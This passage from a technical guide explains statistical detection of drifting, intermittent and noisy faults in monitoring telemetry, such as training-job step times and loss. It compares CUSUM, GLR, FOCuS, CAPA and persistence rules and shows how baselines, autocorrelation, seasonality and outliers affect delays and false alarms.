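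Published detection delays show how much noise matters. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes subject to drifts* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) compares five kinds of detector on linear drift. Knoth's manual page for statistical software, *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, reproduces the paper's results for CUSUMs with an ARL of about 1,730 readings. The next table compares two of these CUSUMs with a calculation that ignores noise.

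| Drift per reading | Assumed shift 0.5, published | Assumed shift 0.5, no noise | Assumed shift 1.5, published | Assumed shift 1.5, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 231 | 389 | 317 | 838 |
| 0.01 | 57 | 69 | 69 | 103 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 14.2 | 16.3 |

The calculation is nearly right for fast drift but greatly overestimates the delay for slow drift. With such a short ARL, noise often brings the CUSUM close to its threshold, and a slight drift is enough to push it over. Knoth also reproduces F. F. Gan's 1992 figures, in which one CUSUM took 475 readings on average to raise an alarm at a drift of 0.0001, by which time the mean had moved by less than 0.05. Siegmund's approximation gives this detector an ARL of only about 740, so noise would have caused many of its alarms anyway. At an ARL of one million, noise rarely raises an alarm within a few hundred readings, so the formulas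 should be more accurate.

Two comparisons favour detectors that fit a slope. Zou and colleagues found that a GLR test for a linear trend performed best overall when the ARL was large. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, reports that over a wide range of drift rates, such a test detected linear drift sooner than a GLR test for a step, and that it better estimated when the drift began. The better estimate may matter more to an engineer than the 4% saving in time. In the example, the step detector's best window starts 152 readings after the drift begins, so the engineer could look for the cause in the wrong part of the log.

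Ready-made software for detecting gradual drift in live data is scarce. The FOCuS packages detect abrupt changes, and the slope-change packages that Romano and colleagues list in their package paper work only on stored data. An operator who does not want to program a slope detector can use the step detector instead with little loss.

### How a self-updating baseline hides drift

All these calculations assume a fixed baseline. Operators often prefer one that updates itself, so that a harmless change, such as a new software version, does not cause alarms indefinitely. A common choice is an exponentially weighted average, which moves a fraction a of the way towards each new reading:

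new baseline = old baseline + a × (reading − old baseline).

On a ramp, each update closes a fraction a of the gap between the stream and its baseline, and the next reading widens the gap by b. The gap therefore changes from g to (1 − a)g + b, and it stops growing when these are equal, at

g = b/a.

With b = 0.001 and a = 0.01, the gap settles at 0.1 standard deviations. It comes within 5% of that value after 300 readings and stays there, while the true drift passes 10 standard deviations after 10,000 readings.

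In the earlier example of a training job, healthy steps took 8.4 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds. After 10,000 steps of this drift, or about a day, each step would take 9.9 seconds, which is 18% longer, but the monitor would show a gap of only 0.015 seconds.

A gap of 0.1 is also hard to find by pooling readings. In a window of 50 readings, it has a strength of 0.7. A step detector that treated the gaps as independent readings would need about 2,800 gaps to reach a threshold of 14, six times as many as it would need with a fixed baseline.

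As with ADWIN, the drift is still visible in the baseline itself, which has risen by almost 10 standard deviations after 10,000 readings.

### Baselines that keep drift visible

Any baseline that adapts to harmless changes will also adapt to some faults. The table compares several designs on the same ramp. Its last column shows how long the gap left by a harmless jump of 2 standard deviations takes to shrink to 0.1.

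| Baseline | Gap after 10,000 readings of drift | Time for a harmless jump to fade |
|---|---|---|
| Self-updating, rate 0.01 | 0.1 | 300 readings |
| Frozen reference period | 10 | never |
| Two averages, rates 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.9 | 3,000 readings |
| Rate 0.01, updates delayed by 1,000 readings | 1.1 | 1,300 readings |
| Fixed reference, reset after approved changes | 10 | until an engineer approves the change |

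**A frozen reference period** keeps the whole drift visible, but it also preserves any error in the reference. As with fixed baselines, a search over long windows eventually flags this error as a fault. Liang and colleagues used a short reference to look for a new wave of COVID-19 in three parts of the United States. They estimated the normal distribution of new cases from the 20 days up to 14 June 2021, and their statistic rose clearly above its threshold around late July. They searched only the latest 20 days, which limits the effect of an error in the reference. In Gaussian data, the typical error of a 20-reading average adds at most about 1 to the strength of a 20-reading window.

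The reference period may contain an unnoticed fault. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) shows that change-points can make readings seem more autocorrelated than they are. A detector that relies on this inflated estimate of autocorrelation can lose much of its power.

**Two moving averages with different update rates** separate when the data drifts, because the slower one lags further behind. With rates of 0.01 and 0.001, noise gives the gap between them a standard deviation of about 0.06 on healthy data. On the example ramp, the gap reaches 5.3 times that value after about 550 readings, compared with 455 for the step detector with a fixed baseline. If the drift is slower than about 0.00036 per reading, the expected gap never reaches this level. The gap also closes when the drift stops, even if the fault remains.

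**Delayed updating** leaves recent readings out of the baseline. If the baseline uses only readings at least 1,000 intervals old, the first 1,000 readings of a drift cannot affect it. The example ramp triggers an alarm well within that time. However, the operator needs an update rate slower than 0.01 to keep the baseline accurate, because at 0.01 the baseline is only as precise as a plain average of 199 readings. A drift ten times slower than the example would eventually leave a gap of just 0.11 between the readings and the baseline, so the operator has to set the delay according to the slowest fault that matters.

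**Resetting after approved changes** lets an engineer decide when to replace the reference period. When an update changes step time for a known reason, the engineer collects a new reference period and records how far the level moved. The detector is less sensitive until the new reference is long enough. An engineer can also approve a fault by mistake, especially if it has grown only slightly since the last reset.

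To guard against this, the engineer can compare each new reference with the original one after subtracting the shifts that the approved changes caused. If the engineer uses 1,000 readings from before each change and 1,000 from after it, the error in each measured shift is about 0.045 standard deviations. Over ten changes these errors combine to about 0.14 standard deviations, so the comparison can still reveal an accumulated drift of one standard deviation.

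### Streams that trend when healthy

Training loss normally falls during a healthy run, so a drift detector cannot use a fixed level as its baseline. It has to measure deviations from an expected curve, which might come from an earlier run or from a formula fitted to the current one. If the curve is slightly wrong, the deviations usually grow with time and look like drift. Monitors that use the loss to predict whether a training run will fail have the same problem.

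Even a straight trend is much harder to extrapolate than a level. Suppose an operator fits a line to 1,000 healthy readings and extends it. The typical error in its slope is √(12/1,000³), or about 0.00011 standard deviations per reading. That error can bring a step detector to the threshold of 14 after about 1,500 further readings, with no fault present. For a level stream, the error in an average of 1,000 readings takes about 28,000 further readings to trigger the same false alarm.

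For a curved example, suppose that the healthy loss of a run after s steps is

2 + 0.2 × (s/10,000)^(−0.5),

with noise of standard deviation 0.02. At step 10,000, an engineer fits a curve that has the correct value at that point but an exponent of −0.51 instead of −0.5. The expected curve then falls slightly too fast, so the healthy loss appears to rise above it. The difference never exceeds 0.0015, or 0.07 standard deviations. Even so, a search over all windows reaches an expected evidence of 14 about 16,000 steps later, when the loss is just 0.0012 above the curve.

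A real fault that slowed learning by the same amount would produce identical deviations, so it is impossible to tell from the stream alone which explanation is right. A detector with a minimum shift size of 0.1 standard deviations, like the one in the FOCuS packages, would miss both.

Refitting the curve as the run continues reduces the error, but the new fit can absorb a real drift. Yakir and colleagues analyse this problem for a healthy straight-line trend with unknown level and slope. Their detector refits the line after every reading and looks for a departure from it. They show that its detection delay can approach the theoretical minimum if enough healthy readings come before the change.

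This condition is unavoidable, as it is for a jump on an unknown baseline. If the slope changes by b after τ healthy readings, the expected evidence never exceeds b²τ³/6, which is the earlier formula with the length of the healthy period in place of the length of the drift. For the expected evidence to exceed a threshold of 14 when the slope changes by 0.001, the healthy period must be longer than 438 readings.

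*Page's sequential procedure in time series regression* (2013) reports that ordinary CUSUM procedures can perform poorly when a change in a regression model comes late. It proposes versions based on Page's method that were more stable in simulations.

If an earlier healthy run used the same model, data and settings, the engineer can subtract its loss at each step instead of fitting a formula. This removes the shared curve, whatever its shape, but doubles the noise variance if the noise in the two runs is independent. Detecting a ramp then takes 2^(1/3) = 1.26 times as long, so the step detector would need about 574 readings instead of 455 to detect the drift of 0.001 per reading.

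## Detecting faults that come and go, and persistence thresholds

A drifting stream keeps producing evidence until someone repairs the fault, whereas an intermittent fault stops producing it each time the stream returns to normal. A detector can try to catch one episode while it lasts or add up evidence over many episodes. Many monitoring systems also apply a persistence threshold, which requires an anomaly to last or recur for a set number of readings before the system raises an alarm. These thresholds prevent false alarms from brief noise but can also hide intermittent faults.

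### One episode of unknown length

Sokolov and colleagues derive three familiar detectors from one principle, comparing the healthy model with the best-fitting episode. The detector this produces depends on what the operator knows about the episode's length.

An operator who knows nothing about how long a fault lasts has to search every possible start and end. As with the scan statistic, the maximum over all these windows is the highest value that a CUSUM has reached so far, so the search raises its alarm at the same reading as an ordinary CUSUM. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) shows that a single threshold limits false alarms for both lasting and temporary changes.

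If the episode can last at most M readings, the detector only has to search start times within the last M readings. This is the window-limited CUSUM for a known shift. If the episode lasts exactly M readings, the detector adds up the evidence from the last M readings, which is a moving average when the noise is Gaussian.

Sokolov and colleagues compared these detectors on a shift of one standard deviation. Episodes lasted 5 to 10 readings in the first test and 7 to 15 in the second, with every length equally likely. The table gives the probability of an alarm during the episode. The local false-alarm probability is the highest chance, over all starting points, of a false alarm within the next 10 readings in the first test and the next 15 in the second.

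| Detector | 5–10 readings, false alarms 1% | 7–15 readings, false alarms 1% | 5–10 readings, false alarms 0.01% | 7–15 readings, false alarms 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.366 | 0.574 | 0.031 | 0.137 |
| Moving average | 0.384 | 0.555 | 0.051 | 0.121 |
| Window-limited CUSUM | 0.395 | 0.584 | 0.064 | 0.163 |
| Modified moving average | 0.418 | 0.581 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

The modified moving average can also raise an alarm before its first window is full, using separate alarm levels for those early readings. After that it follows the same rule as the ordinary moving average, so it has no advantage on a stream that has run for weeks. For the longer episodes at 1%, it differs from the window-limited CUSUM by no more than the simulation error.

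All four detectors miss many episodes because each episode contains little evidence. Even a window that fits the episode exactly has a strength of only 2.2 for 5 readings and 3.2 for 10. A false-alarm probability of 1% in 10 readings means an ARL of only about 1,000 readings, which is less than three hours at one reading every 10 seconds. Lowering that probability to 0.01% raises the ARL to about 100,000 readings, but the best detector then finds only 6% of the shorter episodes.

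The window-limited CUSUM did better with a window as long as the longest episode, because it can still use a shorter stretch inside the window. But the moving average did better with one as short as the shortest episode, because a longer window mixes in healthy readings.

Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points*, found the rule with the highest worst-case probability of detection when an episode has the same chance ϱ of ending after each reading, however long it has lasted. The rule is a CUSUM that adds log(1 − ϱ), a negative number, to the evidence from each reading. For episodes that average 10 readings, this subtracts 0.105 per reading. For a shift of 2, at a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in 20 readings, the optimal rule detected only slightly more episodes than an ordinary CUSUM (61.8% compared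 with 61.2%).

A moving average of 10 readings detected only about 50% of these episodes, but it outperformed the modified CUSUM when every episode was as long as its window. For a shift of 1.2 lasting exactly 10 readings, it detected 55% of episodes, compared with 47% for the modified CUSUM. It also doesn't require a guess at the size of the shift. When episodes varied in length and the true shift was 1, the moving average detected 25%, compared with 17% for a modified CUSUM tuned to a shift of 2.

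In these results, no single detector is best for episodes of unknown length. *Chasing Lightning* (2026) makes the same point about satellite navigation interference whose length is unknown in advance. Wu and Siegmund recommend an exponentially weighted average of the readings, which needs no assumed episode length and is easy to update. With a weight of 0.05 for each new reading, it detected temporary signals about as well as a GLR test over windows of 20 to 50 readings. The moving average's performance in their comparison depended heavily on its window length.

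Some faults make a late alarm worthless. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) looks for the rule most likely to raise an alarm in time. If the alarm has to come on the first faulty reading, the best rule applies a limit to each reading separately. If it may come within the first few, the best rule adds up the likelihood ratios for all start times within that period, and its alarm limit depends on the most recent readings. A constant limit is nearly optimal when the period is long compared with log(ARL) divided by half the squared shift, which is about 28 readings for a shift of 1 and an ARL of one million.

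Their model allows several episodes, but the detector uses only the last few readings, so each episode is a separate chance of detection. If that chance is 6.4%, as it is for the window-limited CUSUM in the third column of the table, detection becomes more likely than not after 11 episodes.

### Adding up evidence from repeated episodes

A CUSUM can in principle carry evidence from one episode to the next. Suppose that a fault of size a has a duty cycle p, so a fraction p of all readings are faulty. A CUSUM with an assumed shift m gains m(a − m/2) on average from a faulty reading and loses m²/2 on a healthy one. The average change per reading is

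pma − m²/2.

If the operator sets m to the full size a, the average gain is positive only when the duty cycle exceeds one half. At lower duty cycles, the CUSUM loses between episodes what it gained during them. It accumulates evidence only if m is below 2pa. The average gain is largest when m equals pa, the average shift over healthy and faulty readings together.

For example, suppose a fault of size 1 is active for 10 readings out of every 50, a duty cycle of 20%. A CUSUM with m = 1 gains about 5 during each episode and loses it over the next 10 healthy readings, with 30 more healthy readings to follow before the fault returns. A CUSUM with m = 0.2 gains only 1.8 per episode but loses just 0.8 before the next, for a net gain of 1.0 per cycle. It reaches a threshold of 13.8, which guarantees an ARL of at least one million, after about 14 episodes, or 690 readings.

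FOCuS does this without tuning because it tests every window length. But all of these detectors use only the mean, which is a poor summary of a strong, rare fault.

Consider a fault that raises single readings by 4 standard deviations, at random, 5% of the time. The average shift is 0.2, so a detector of the mean collects 0.2²/2 = 0.02 units of evidence per reading. Another detector could ignore the exact values and count readings above 3. A healthy reading exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, and a faulty one with probability 0.84. With the fault present, the overall rate is

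q = 0.05 × 0.84 + 0.95 × 0.00135 = 0.043.

The average evidence from one reading is then

q log(q/0.00135) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.99865) = 0.11,

more than five times as much as the mean provides. The table gives the number of readings needed to accumulate 13.8 units on average. The last row uses no accumulated evidence, so its figure is the average wait for a single faulty reading to pass the limit.

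| Detector | Evidence per reading | Readings before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM for the average shift of 0.2 | 0.02 | 690 |
| Count of readings above 3 | 0.11 | 126 |
| Full likelihood, with known size and duty cycle | 0.22 | 62 |
| Limit of 4.75 on single readings | – | 89 |

The single-reading limit does better than the counting detector here, but only because Gaussian noise so rarely reaches 4.75. If one healthy reading in 1,000 were an isolated outlier far above any sensible limit, the single-reading limit would raise a false alarm about every 1,000 readings. The counting detector would only need the healthy rate in its formula changed to 0.00235. Its evidence would fall to 0.089 per reading, and it would take 155 readings to detect the fault instead of 126.

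The level also affects how much healthy data an operator needs to measure the healthy rate. Counting readings above 3.75 would give slightly more evidence, about 0.15 per reading. But healthy Gaussian readings exceed 3.75 only about once in 11,000, compared with once in 740 for a level of 3, so measuring the rate takes 15 times as much data.

### A model that switches the fault on and off

A Bayesian detector can include the switching in its model. James, Ford and Molloy (2018), in *Quickest Detection of Intermittent Signals With Application to Vision Based Aircraft Detection*, assume that a healthy stream becomes faulty at the next reading with probability ρ, and that a faulty one stays faulty with probability a. If P is the current probability that the fault is active, the probability for the next reading, before the detector sees it, is

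ρ(1 − P) + aP.

The detector then updates this probability with Bayes' rule, according to how well the new reading fits each state. It raises an alarm when the probability reaches a threshold h. James and colleagues prove that a rule of this form is optimal when each faulty reading before the alarm incurs a fixed penalty and so does an alarm in a healthy state.

Their simulated example compares this rule with the same rule at a = 1, which assumes the change is permanent. The fault was a shift of 0.45 standard deviations that first appeared at reading 600. With ρ = 0.01, a = 0.99 and h = 0.7, the switching rule raised its alarm at reading 617. The permanent-change rule raised a false alarm at reading 223.

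The permanent rule's prior put it at a disadvantage. With a 1% chance of a permanent change at each reading, the prior probability that the change has already happened reaches 89% by reading 223. The switching model's prior never rises above 50% with these settings. James and colleagues built this example by hand with an arbitrary threshold, but the switching rule also did better in 1,000 simulated cases over a range of thresholds.

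When the rule raises an alarm, the chance that the fault is inactive at that moment is at most 1 − h, or 30% in the example. This guarantee depends on the switching model being right and, as with other Bayesian detectors, does not give an ARL. A threshold of 0.7 is easy to reach, since it requires odds of only 7 to 3.

The probability P describes only the present, so it falls after each episode. To decide whether a machine has a recurring fault, an operator can compare how well the switching model and the healthy model predict the whole record. Adding up the logarithm of their likelihood ratio over all readings keeps the evidence from earlier episodes. The third detector in the table above does this for isolated faulty readings. James and colleagues also derive a filter that estimates how many readings the fault has been active for. Dividing that count by the total number of readings estimates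 the duty cycle.

### Collective anomalies with a minimum length

CAPA (Collective And Point Anomaly) separates episodes from isolated outliers. *Real Time Anomaly Detection And Categorisation* (Fisch, Bardwell and Eckley, 2020) adapts it to live data. The algorithm tests whether each new reading is healthy, a single outlier, or the latest reading of an episode with its own level. The operator sets a minimum and a maximum length for episodes.

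In the version for changes in level, each reading labelled healthy adds its squared distance from the baseline, in standard deviations, to a total score. A reading labelled as a single outlier adds a fixed penalty instead. An episode adds its readings' squared distances from their own average, plus another penalty. The algorithm labels the whole stream so far to minimise the score, so it can revise earlier labels. In one example with a minimum episode length of five readings, it labelled the first four readings of an episode as separate outliers, then relabelled all five as an episode when the fifth arrived.

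The penalty λ determines the false-alarm rate. Fisch and colleagues prove that, for independent Gaussian readings with a known baseline, the logarithm of the ARL approaches λ/2 as λ grows. An ARL of one million therefore requires a λ of about 27.6. They also recommend a maximum length of at least λ/d², where d is the smallest shift that matters. At this λ, that is 690 readings for a shift of 0.2. With a much smaller maximum, detecting a faint fault takes about as long as a false alarm takes to occur.

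To be reported separately, each episode must reduce the cost by more than its own penalty of 27.6. Ten readings with a shift of 1 reduce it by only about 10, so the algorithm would usually miss every episode of the earlier fault with a 20% duty cycle. If the maximum length allows, it could still report one long anomaly with an average shift of 0.2. The accuracy guarantee in the original paper, *A linear time method for the detection of point and collective anomalies* (2018), similarly requires every episode, and every gap between episodes, to exceed a length that grows as the fault becomes fainter.

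The algorithm estimates the baseline from the median and interquartile range, updating both as data arrive. This suits intermittent faults because brief episodes hardly affect a median. A fault of 4 standard deviations with a 5% duty cycle raises the average by 0.2 standard deviations but the median by only about 0.07. *anomaly* (2020) describes a software package for the CAPA methods. The package can also search several streams for an episode that starts and ends at slightly different times in each, as might happen when one fault spreads through several machines.

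### Persistence rules and their false alarms

The simplest persistence rule raises an alarm after k readings in a row above a limit. A more tolerant rule requires only k of the last m readings to be above it. Monitoring software often has a minimum alarm duration instead, so a condition must stay true for, say, ten minutes before the software notifies anyone. Minder, a detector for training clusters, has a continuity rule of this kind.

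These rules seem to offer very low false-alarm rates. If a healthy reading exceeds the limit 1% of the time and the readings are independent, the probability that five in a row exceed it is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. At one reading every 10 seconds, a stream would produce such a run about once every 3,200 years.

Autocorrelation makes such runs far more common. Suppose the limit still has an exceedance rate of 1%, but each exceedance makes the next reading 50% likely to exceed it too. The probability of five in a row at a given position is now

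0.01 × 0.5⁴ = 0.000625,

or about 6 in 10,000. Half of these positions belong to runs that had already reached five, so a new alarm occurs about once in 3,200 readings. That is 2.7 false alarms a day on each stream, instead of one in 3,200 years.

Three exceedances in a row would be enough to reach an average run length (ARL) of one million readings if the readings were independent. If each exceedance has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the rule needs 14 in a row. An operator can check for this dependence by measuring how often one exceedance follows another in healthy data.

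A detector that pools readings creates the same dependence, even when the readings themselves are independent. Two neighbouring averages of 50 readings share 49 of them. In Gaussian noise, if one average is at least three standard deviations of the average too high, there is nearly a three-in-four chance that the next one is too. Requiring an alarm to last a few readings therefore removes few false alarms from such a detector.

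### A persistence rule is a fixed window

A rule that requires five readings in a row above the limit uses a window of five, so it has the same weakness as any other short window. It also ignores how far each reading is above the limit.

If healthy readings exceed a limit 1% of the time, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations raises that rate to 20%. The probability that five given consecutive readings all exceed the limit is then only about 0.0004. The probability that at least three of the five exceed it is about 0.06, but independent healthy readings also meet this three-of-five rule about 100,000 times as often as the five-in-a-row rule.

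For a fair comparison, each rule in the next table has its own limit, set so that the rule has a one-in-a-million chance of being met at any given position in healthy, independent Gaussian data. The last column covers the case where all five readings are shifted by 1.5.

| Rule | Limit | Chance of an alarm at a given position |
|---|---|---|
| Five in a row | 1.53 per reading | 2.8% |
| At least four of five | 2.03 per reading | 3.0% |
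| At least three of five | 2.60 per reading | 2.0% |
| Average of five | strength of 4.75 | 8.1% |

The average finds the fault about three times as often because it uses the size of every reading. But even the average cannot detect a faint fault from only five readings. The following table compares the mean wait for the five-in-a-row rule with the mean waits for two CUSUMs. The CUSUM figures use Siegmund's approximation, and all three methods have an ARL of about one million.

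| Lasting shift | Five in a row above 1.53 | CUSUM, assumed shift 1 | CUSUM, assumed shift 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 168,000 | 14,500 | 445 |
| 1 | 600 | 24 | 54 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 26 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |

An operator whose CUSUM raises too many false alarms can also increase its threshold. Each increase of 2.3, the logarithm of 10, makes the ARL about ten times as long. If the CUSUM is tuned to the actual shift, this adds about 5 readings to the delay for a shift of 1, and 115 for a shift of 0.2. At least when the readings are independent and fit the model, such a CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for its ARL, so adding a persistence rule cannot reduce false alarms by the same amount with a shorter worst-case delay.

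Persistence rules are more useful against outliers. A single faulty measurement of 50 standard deviations adds 49.5 to a CUSUM with m = 1, which is enough to pass any reasonable threshold, but it counts as only one reading towards a run of five. The operator can get this protection without a run rule by capping each reading at, say, 3 before the CUSUM uses it. No reading can then add more than 2.5, so reaching a threshold of 12 takes at least five readings. They need not be consecutive, since a healthy reading in between usually reduces the total rather than resetting it.

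Restarting the count after each reading below the limit is especially harmful when a fault is intermittent. If a fault comes in episodes of three readings, separated by readings below the limit, it never produces five in a row above it, no matter how often it returns. For the earlier fault of size 4 that affects 5% of readings at random, the chance of five in a row above 3, starting at any given reading, is less than one in 5 million. The chance that at least five of 87 readings are above 3, consecutive or not, is about one in three with this fault and less than one in 5 million in healthy data.

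The number 87 comes from the counting detector. Each reading above 3 adds 3.47 to the detector's total, and each other reading subtracts 0.043. Starting from zero, the total reaches 13.8 after four exceedances within 5 readings, five within 87, or six within 168. This is equivalent to running many k-of-m rules together, with a longer window for each additional exceedance.

Engineers who run online services often combine a long window with a short one. For example, an alert may require the error rate to exceed 1% over both the last hour and the last five minutes. The hourly rate is evidence that the problem matters, and the five-minute rate shows that it is still happening. Suppose the healthy error rate is 0.1%, a fault raises it to 10%, and traffic is constant. The hourly average passes 1% after 5.5 minutes of the fault. If the fault lasts ten minutes, the hourly average stays above 1% for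 another 54 minutes, but the five-minute average falls below 1% 4.5 minutes after the fault ends, and the alert stops.

How the alert responds to an intermittent fault depends on the fault's duty cycle. If the same fault is active for one minute in every fifteen, the hourly average is 0.76%, so the alert never starts. At one minute in every ten, the hourly average stays at 1.09%, and the five-minute average is above 1% for about five minutes after each episode begins to register, so the alert turns on and off every ten minutes. If the operator also requires the condition to last ten minutes before anyone is notified, the timer restarts each time and no notification is sent. A rule that counts how often the alert has started in the last hour would catch this fault, because it does not require the condition to stay true between episodes.

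## Controlling false alarms in correlated, seasonal and heavy-tailed telemetry

Autocorrelation raised a persistence rule's expected false alarms from one in 3,200 years to almost three a day. CUSUM and FOCuS are vulnerable too, because the thresholds given so far assume independent Gaussian readings around a fixed level. Real telemetry often has readings that resemble their neighbours, levels that follow the time of day, and occasional values far outside the usual range. An operator can correct for each of these, but the correction usually lengthens the detection delay.

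### What autocorrelation does to a threshold

A GPU that is hot now will still be hot ten seconds later, and network congestion can last for minutes. In the simplest model of such dependence, each reading keeps a fraction f of the previous reading's distance from the baseline and adds fresh noise. Neighbouring readings then tend to err in the same direction, so averaging cancels less of the noise. Compared with independent readings, the variance of a long average is larger by a factor of

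V = (1 + f) / (1 − f).

At f = 0.5, V is 3, and the strength of a long window scatters √3 times as much as it should. An alarm level of 5 is therefore only 2.9 true standard deviations above the mean, and about one healthy window in 500 exceeds it instead of one in 3.5 million.

As a rough rule, the ARL grows exponentially with the threshold divided by the variance. A CUSUM threshold of 13.8 gives an ARL of about e^13.8, or one million readings. Tripling the variance cuts the ARL to about e^(13.8/3), or 100 readings. At one reading every 10 seconds, the expected time to a false alarm falls from 116 days to 17 minutes.

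The rule leaves out a factor that matters most for detectors of small shifts. A better approximation treats the CUSUM as a continuous random walk with the larger variance:

ARL ≈ (2V/m²) × (e^(λ/V) − λ/V − 1),

where m is the assumed shift and λ the threshold. In the table, λ gives each detector an ARL of one million when the readings are independent.

| f | V | ARL by the rough rule | ARL for m = 1 | ARL for m = 0.2 |
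|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 81,000 | 110,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1,700 | 4,300 | 19,000 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 100 | 440 | 3,400 |

The estimates differ too much to use for setting a threshold. But in all of them, a correlation of 0.1, which is hard to see on a plot, shortens the ARL by at least four-fifths, and a correlation of 0.5 shortens it by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

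A higher threshold can restore the ARL of a CUSUM, because its evidence still falls on average while the stream is healthy. This does not work for every detector. *A Log-Linear Non-Parametric Online Changepoint Detection Algorithm based on Functional Pruning* (Romano, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2024) excludes a kernel-based CUSUM from its simulations of dependent data because the detector's statistic rises on average even without a change, so it raises false alarms however high the threshold.

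### Correcting for dependence

One repair is to keep the detector but replace the ordinary variance with the long-run variance, which includes the effect of dependence. To estimate it, the operator cuts a healthy record into blocks of, say, 100 readings, averages each block, and multiplies the variance of these averages by 100. If the long-run variance is three times the ordinary variance, detecting a small lasting shift takes three times as long. For a shift of 0.2 and an ARL of one million, the delay rises from about 690 readings to about 2,070.

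The estimate has to be accurate. With 100 blocks its typical error is 14%, and by the rough rule an estimate 14% too low reduces an intended ARL of one million to about 140,000. The correction is also too strong for short windows. At f = 0.5, the variance of a five-reading average is only 2.2 times the independent value, and the variance of a single reading does not change. The correction would therefore reduce a sudden spike of 5 standard deviations to 2.9.

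The other fix is to remove the dependence by predicting each reading from the previous one and running the detector on the prediction errors, which are independent if the model is right. Romano and colleagues' R and Python packages for FOCuS include a detector for such autoregressive data.

Subtracting the predictions also weakens the signal of a fault. When a stream jumps by d, the first prediction error shifts by the full d, but later errors shift by only (1 − f)d because the predictions rise with the stream. At f = 0.5, these shifts equal 1.15d and 0.58d in standard deviations of the prediction error. Since 0.58 is 1/√3, the delay for a small lasting shift also triples. No detector can avoid this increase, because correlated readings contain less information about the level. Large jumps are easier to detect this way, since they appear at full size in the first error.

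Some dependence remains if the estimate of f is wrong. If the true f is 0.5, an estimate from 1,000 healthy readings is typically off by about 0.03. An estimate that is 0.03 too low would reduce an ARL of one million to roughly 250,000.

Sometimes the monitoring software causes the dependence. If it reports a one-minute average every ten seconds, successive reports share five-sixths of their data, and V is 6 even when the underlying values are independent. Keeping one report per minute removes this dependence and loses almost no information.

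### Daily and weekly cycles

The load on a model service rises and falls over its users' day, and latency often follows the same pattern. A search over all window lengths will find this cycle. With one reading every 10 seconds, a daily sine wave with an amplitude of only 0.11 standard deviations has an expected strength of 5 in a window of about nine hours around its peak.

The usual fix is to subtract a weekly profile, such as the average for each hour of the week over the last k weeks. Because the profile is itself noisy, subtracting it multiplies the variance by about 1 + 1/k for windows of an hour or more within one week. With four weeks of history, detection takes 25% longer at the same ARL, and with one week it takes twice as long. A smooth daily curve with a few parameters adds less noise but may not fit a sharp rise at the start of the working day.

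Any profile can come to include a fault that recurs on a schedule. If a nightly backup job has slowed a machine at 2 a.m. for a month, the profile includes the slowdown as normal behavior. The operator can look for such faults by comparing the profile with an older one or with the profiles of similar machines.

### Checkpoints and deployments

Training jobs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which they can restart. If saving adds 30 seconds to a step and healthy step times have a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds, that step is 200 standard deviations too long. The job's log shows when each save happened, so the operator can remove these steps from the step-time stream and record the saving times as a separate stream. With a checkpoint every 500 steps of 8.4 seconds, the separate stream produces only one reading every 70 minutes, so the 25 readings needed to detect a shift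 of 1 standard deviation take 29 hours.

Deploying a new model or software version can change the level permanently. After an approved change, the operator can collect a new reference period, as with drifting streams, but frequent restarts make the detector less sensitive. If an operator deploys daily and restarts the detector each time, the day's 8,640 readings must supply both the baseline and the evidence. Even if the fault begins halfway through the day, its expected strength reaches 5 only if the shift is at least 0.11.

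When the deployment time is known, the operator can also compare the 1,000 readings before it with the 1,000 after it, without searching over start times. If the readings are independent, a harmless deployment produces a strength above 3 in either direction about once in 370 times, so an alarm level of 3 may be acceptable. The expected strength reaches that level at a shift of 0.13, compared with 0.25 for a search with an alarm level of 5.6. The test doesn't show whether a change was intended, so an engineer still has to judge each result.

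### Outliers

Suppose one reading in 1,000 is an isolated outlier, ten standard deviations too high. In a search over all windows with an alarm level of 5, each outlier causes a false alarm, so the ARL is at most about 1,000 readings. Raising the level above 10 prevents these alarms, but detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations then takes more than 2,500 readings instead of 625.

One solution is to cap each reading at 3, as suggested earlier for a CUSUM. R-FOCuS, the robust version of FOCuS, instead uses a *biweight loss*, which is the squared distance between a reading and a level, capped at K². With K = 3, a reading of 50 has the maximum loss of 9 for both the baseline of 0 and a shifted level of 1, so it provides no evidence for either. Capping the reading itself at 3 would add 2.5 in favour of the shifted level.

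FOCuS searches over all shifts, including the shift to 50 that fits this reading perfectly, but the reading still adds only K²/2 = 4.5, well below a threshold of 12.5. If the stream has jumped to 50, the next two readings add 4.5 each, and the detector raises an alarm on the third reading, when the total reaches 13.5. Isolated outliers do not add up like this, because the healthy readings between them count against the new level.

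This protection delays detection only slightly in Gaussian noise if K is large enough. Detecting a small shift takes about 3% more readings with K = 3 and 35% more with K = 2. The algorithm also needs more computation, because the evidence for each start time is no longer a single parabola.

### Counting readings instead of averaging them

Non-parametric FOCuS (NP-FOCuS), Romano and colleagues' algorithm, does not need a formula for the noise. It first computes a set of levels from healthy data, such as the value that 90% of readings stay below. For each level, it records whether each new reading is below it, then uses a version of FOCuS for yes-or-no data to search for a change in the proportion of readings below that level. It raises an alarm if the sum of the resulting statistics is too large, which helps detect small shifts of the whole distribution, or if the largest statistic is too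 large, which helps detect changes in one tail.

An outlier 50 standard deviations above the mean counts the same as a reading just above the highest level. The result is also the same whether latency is recorded in seconds, in milliseconds or on a log scale. Computation is proportional to the number of levels, but Romano and colleagues found little benefit from using more than 15.

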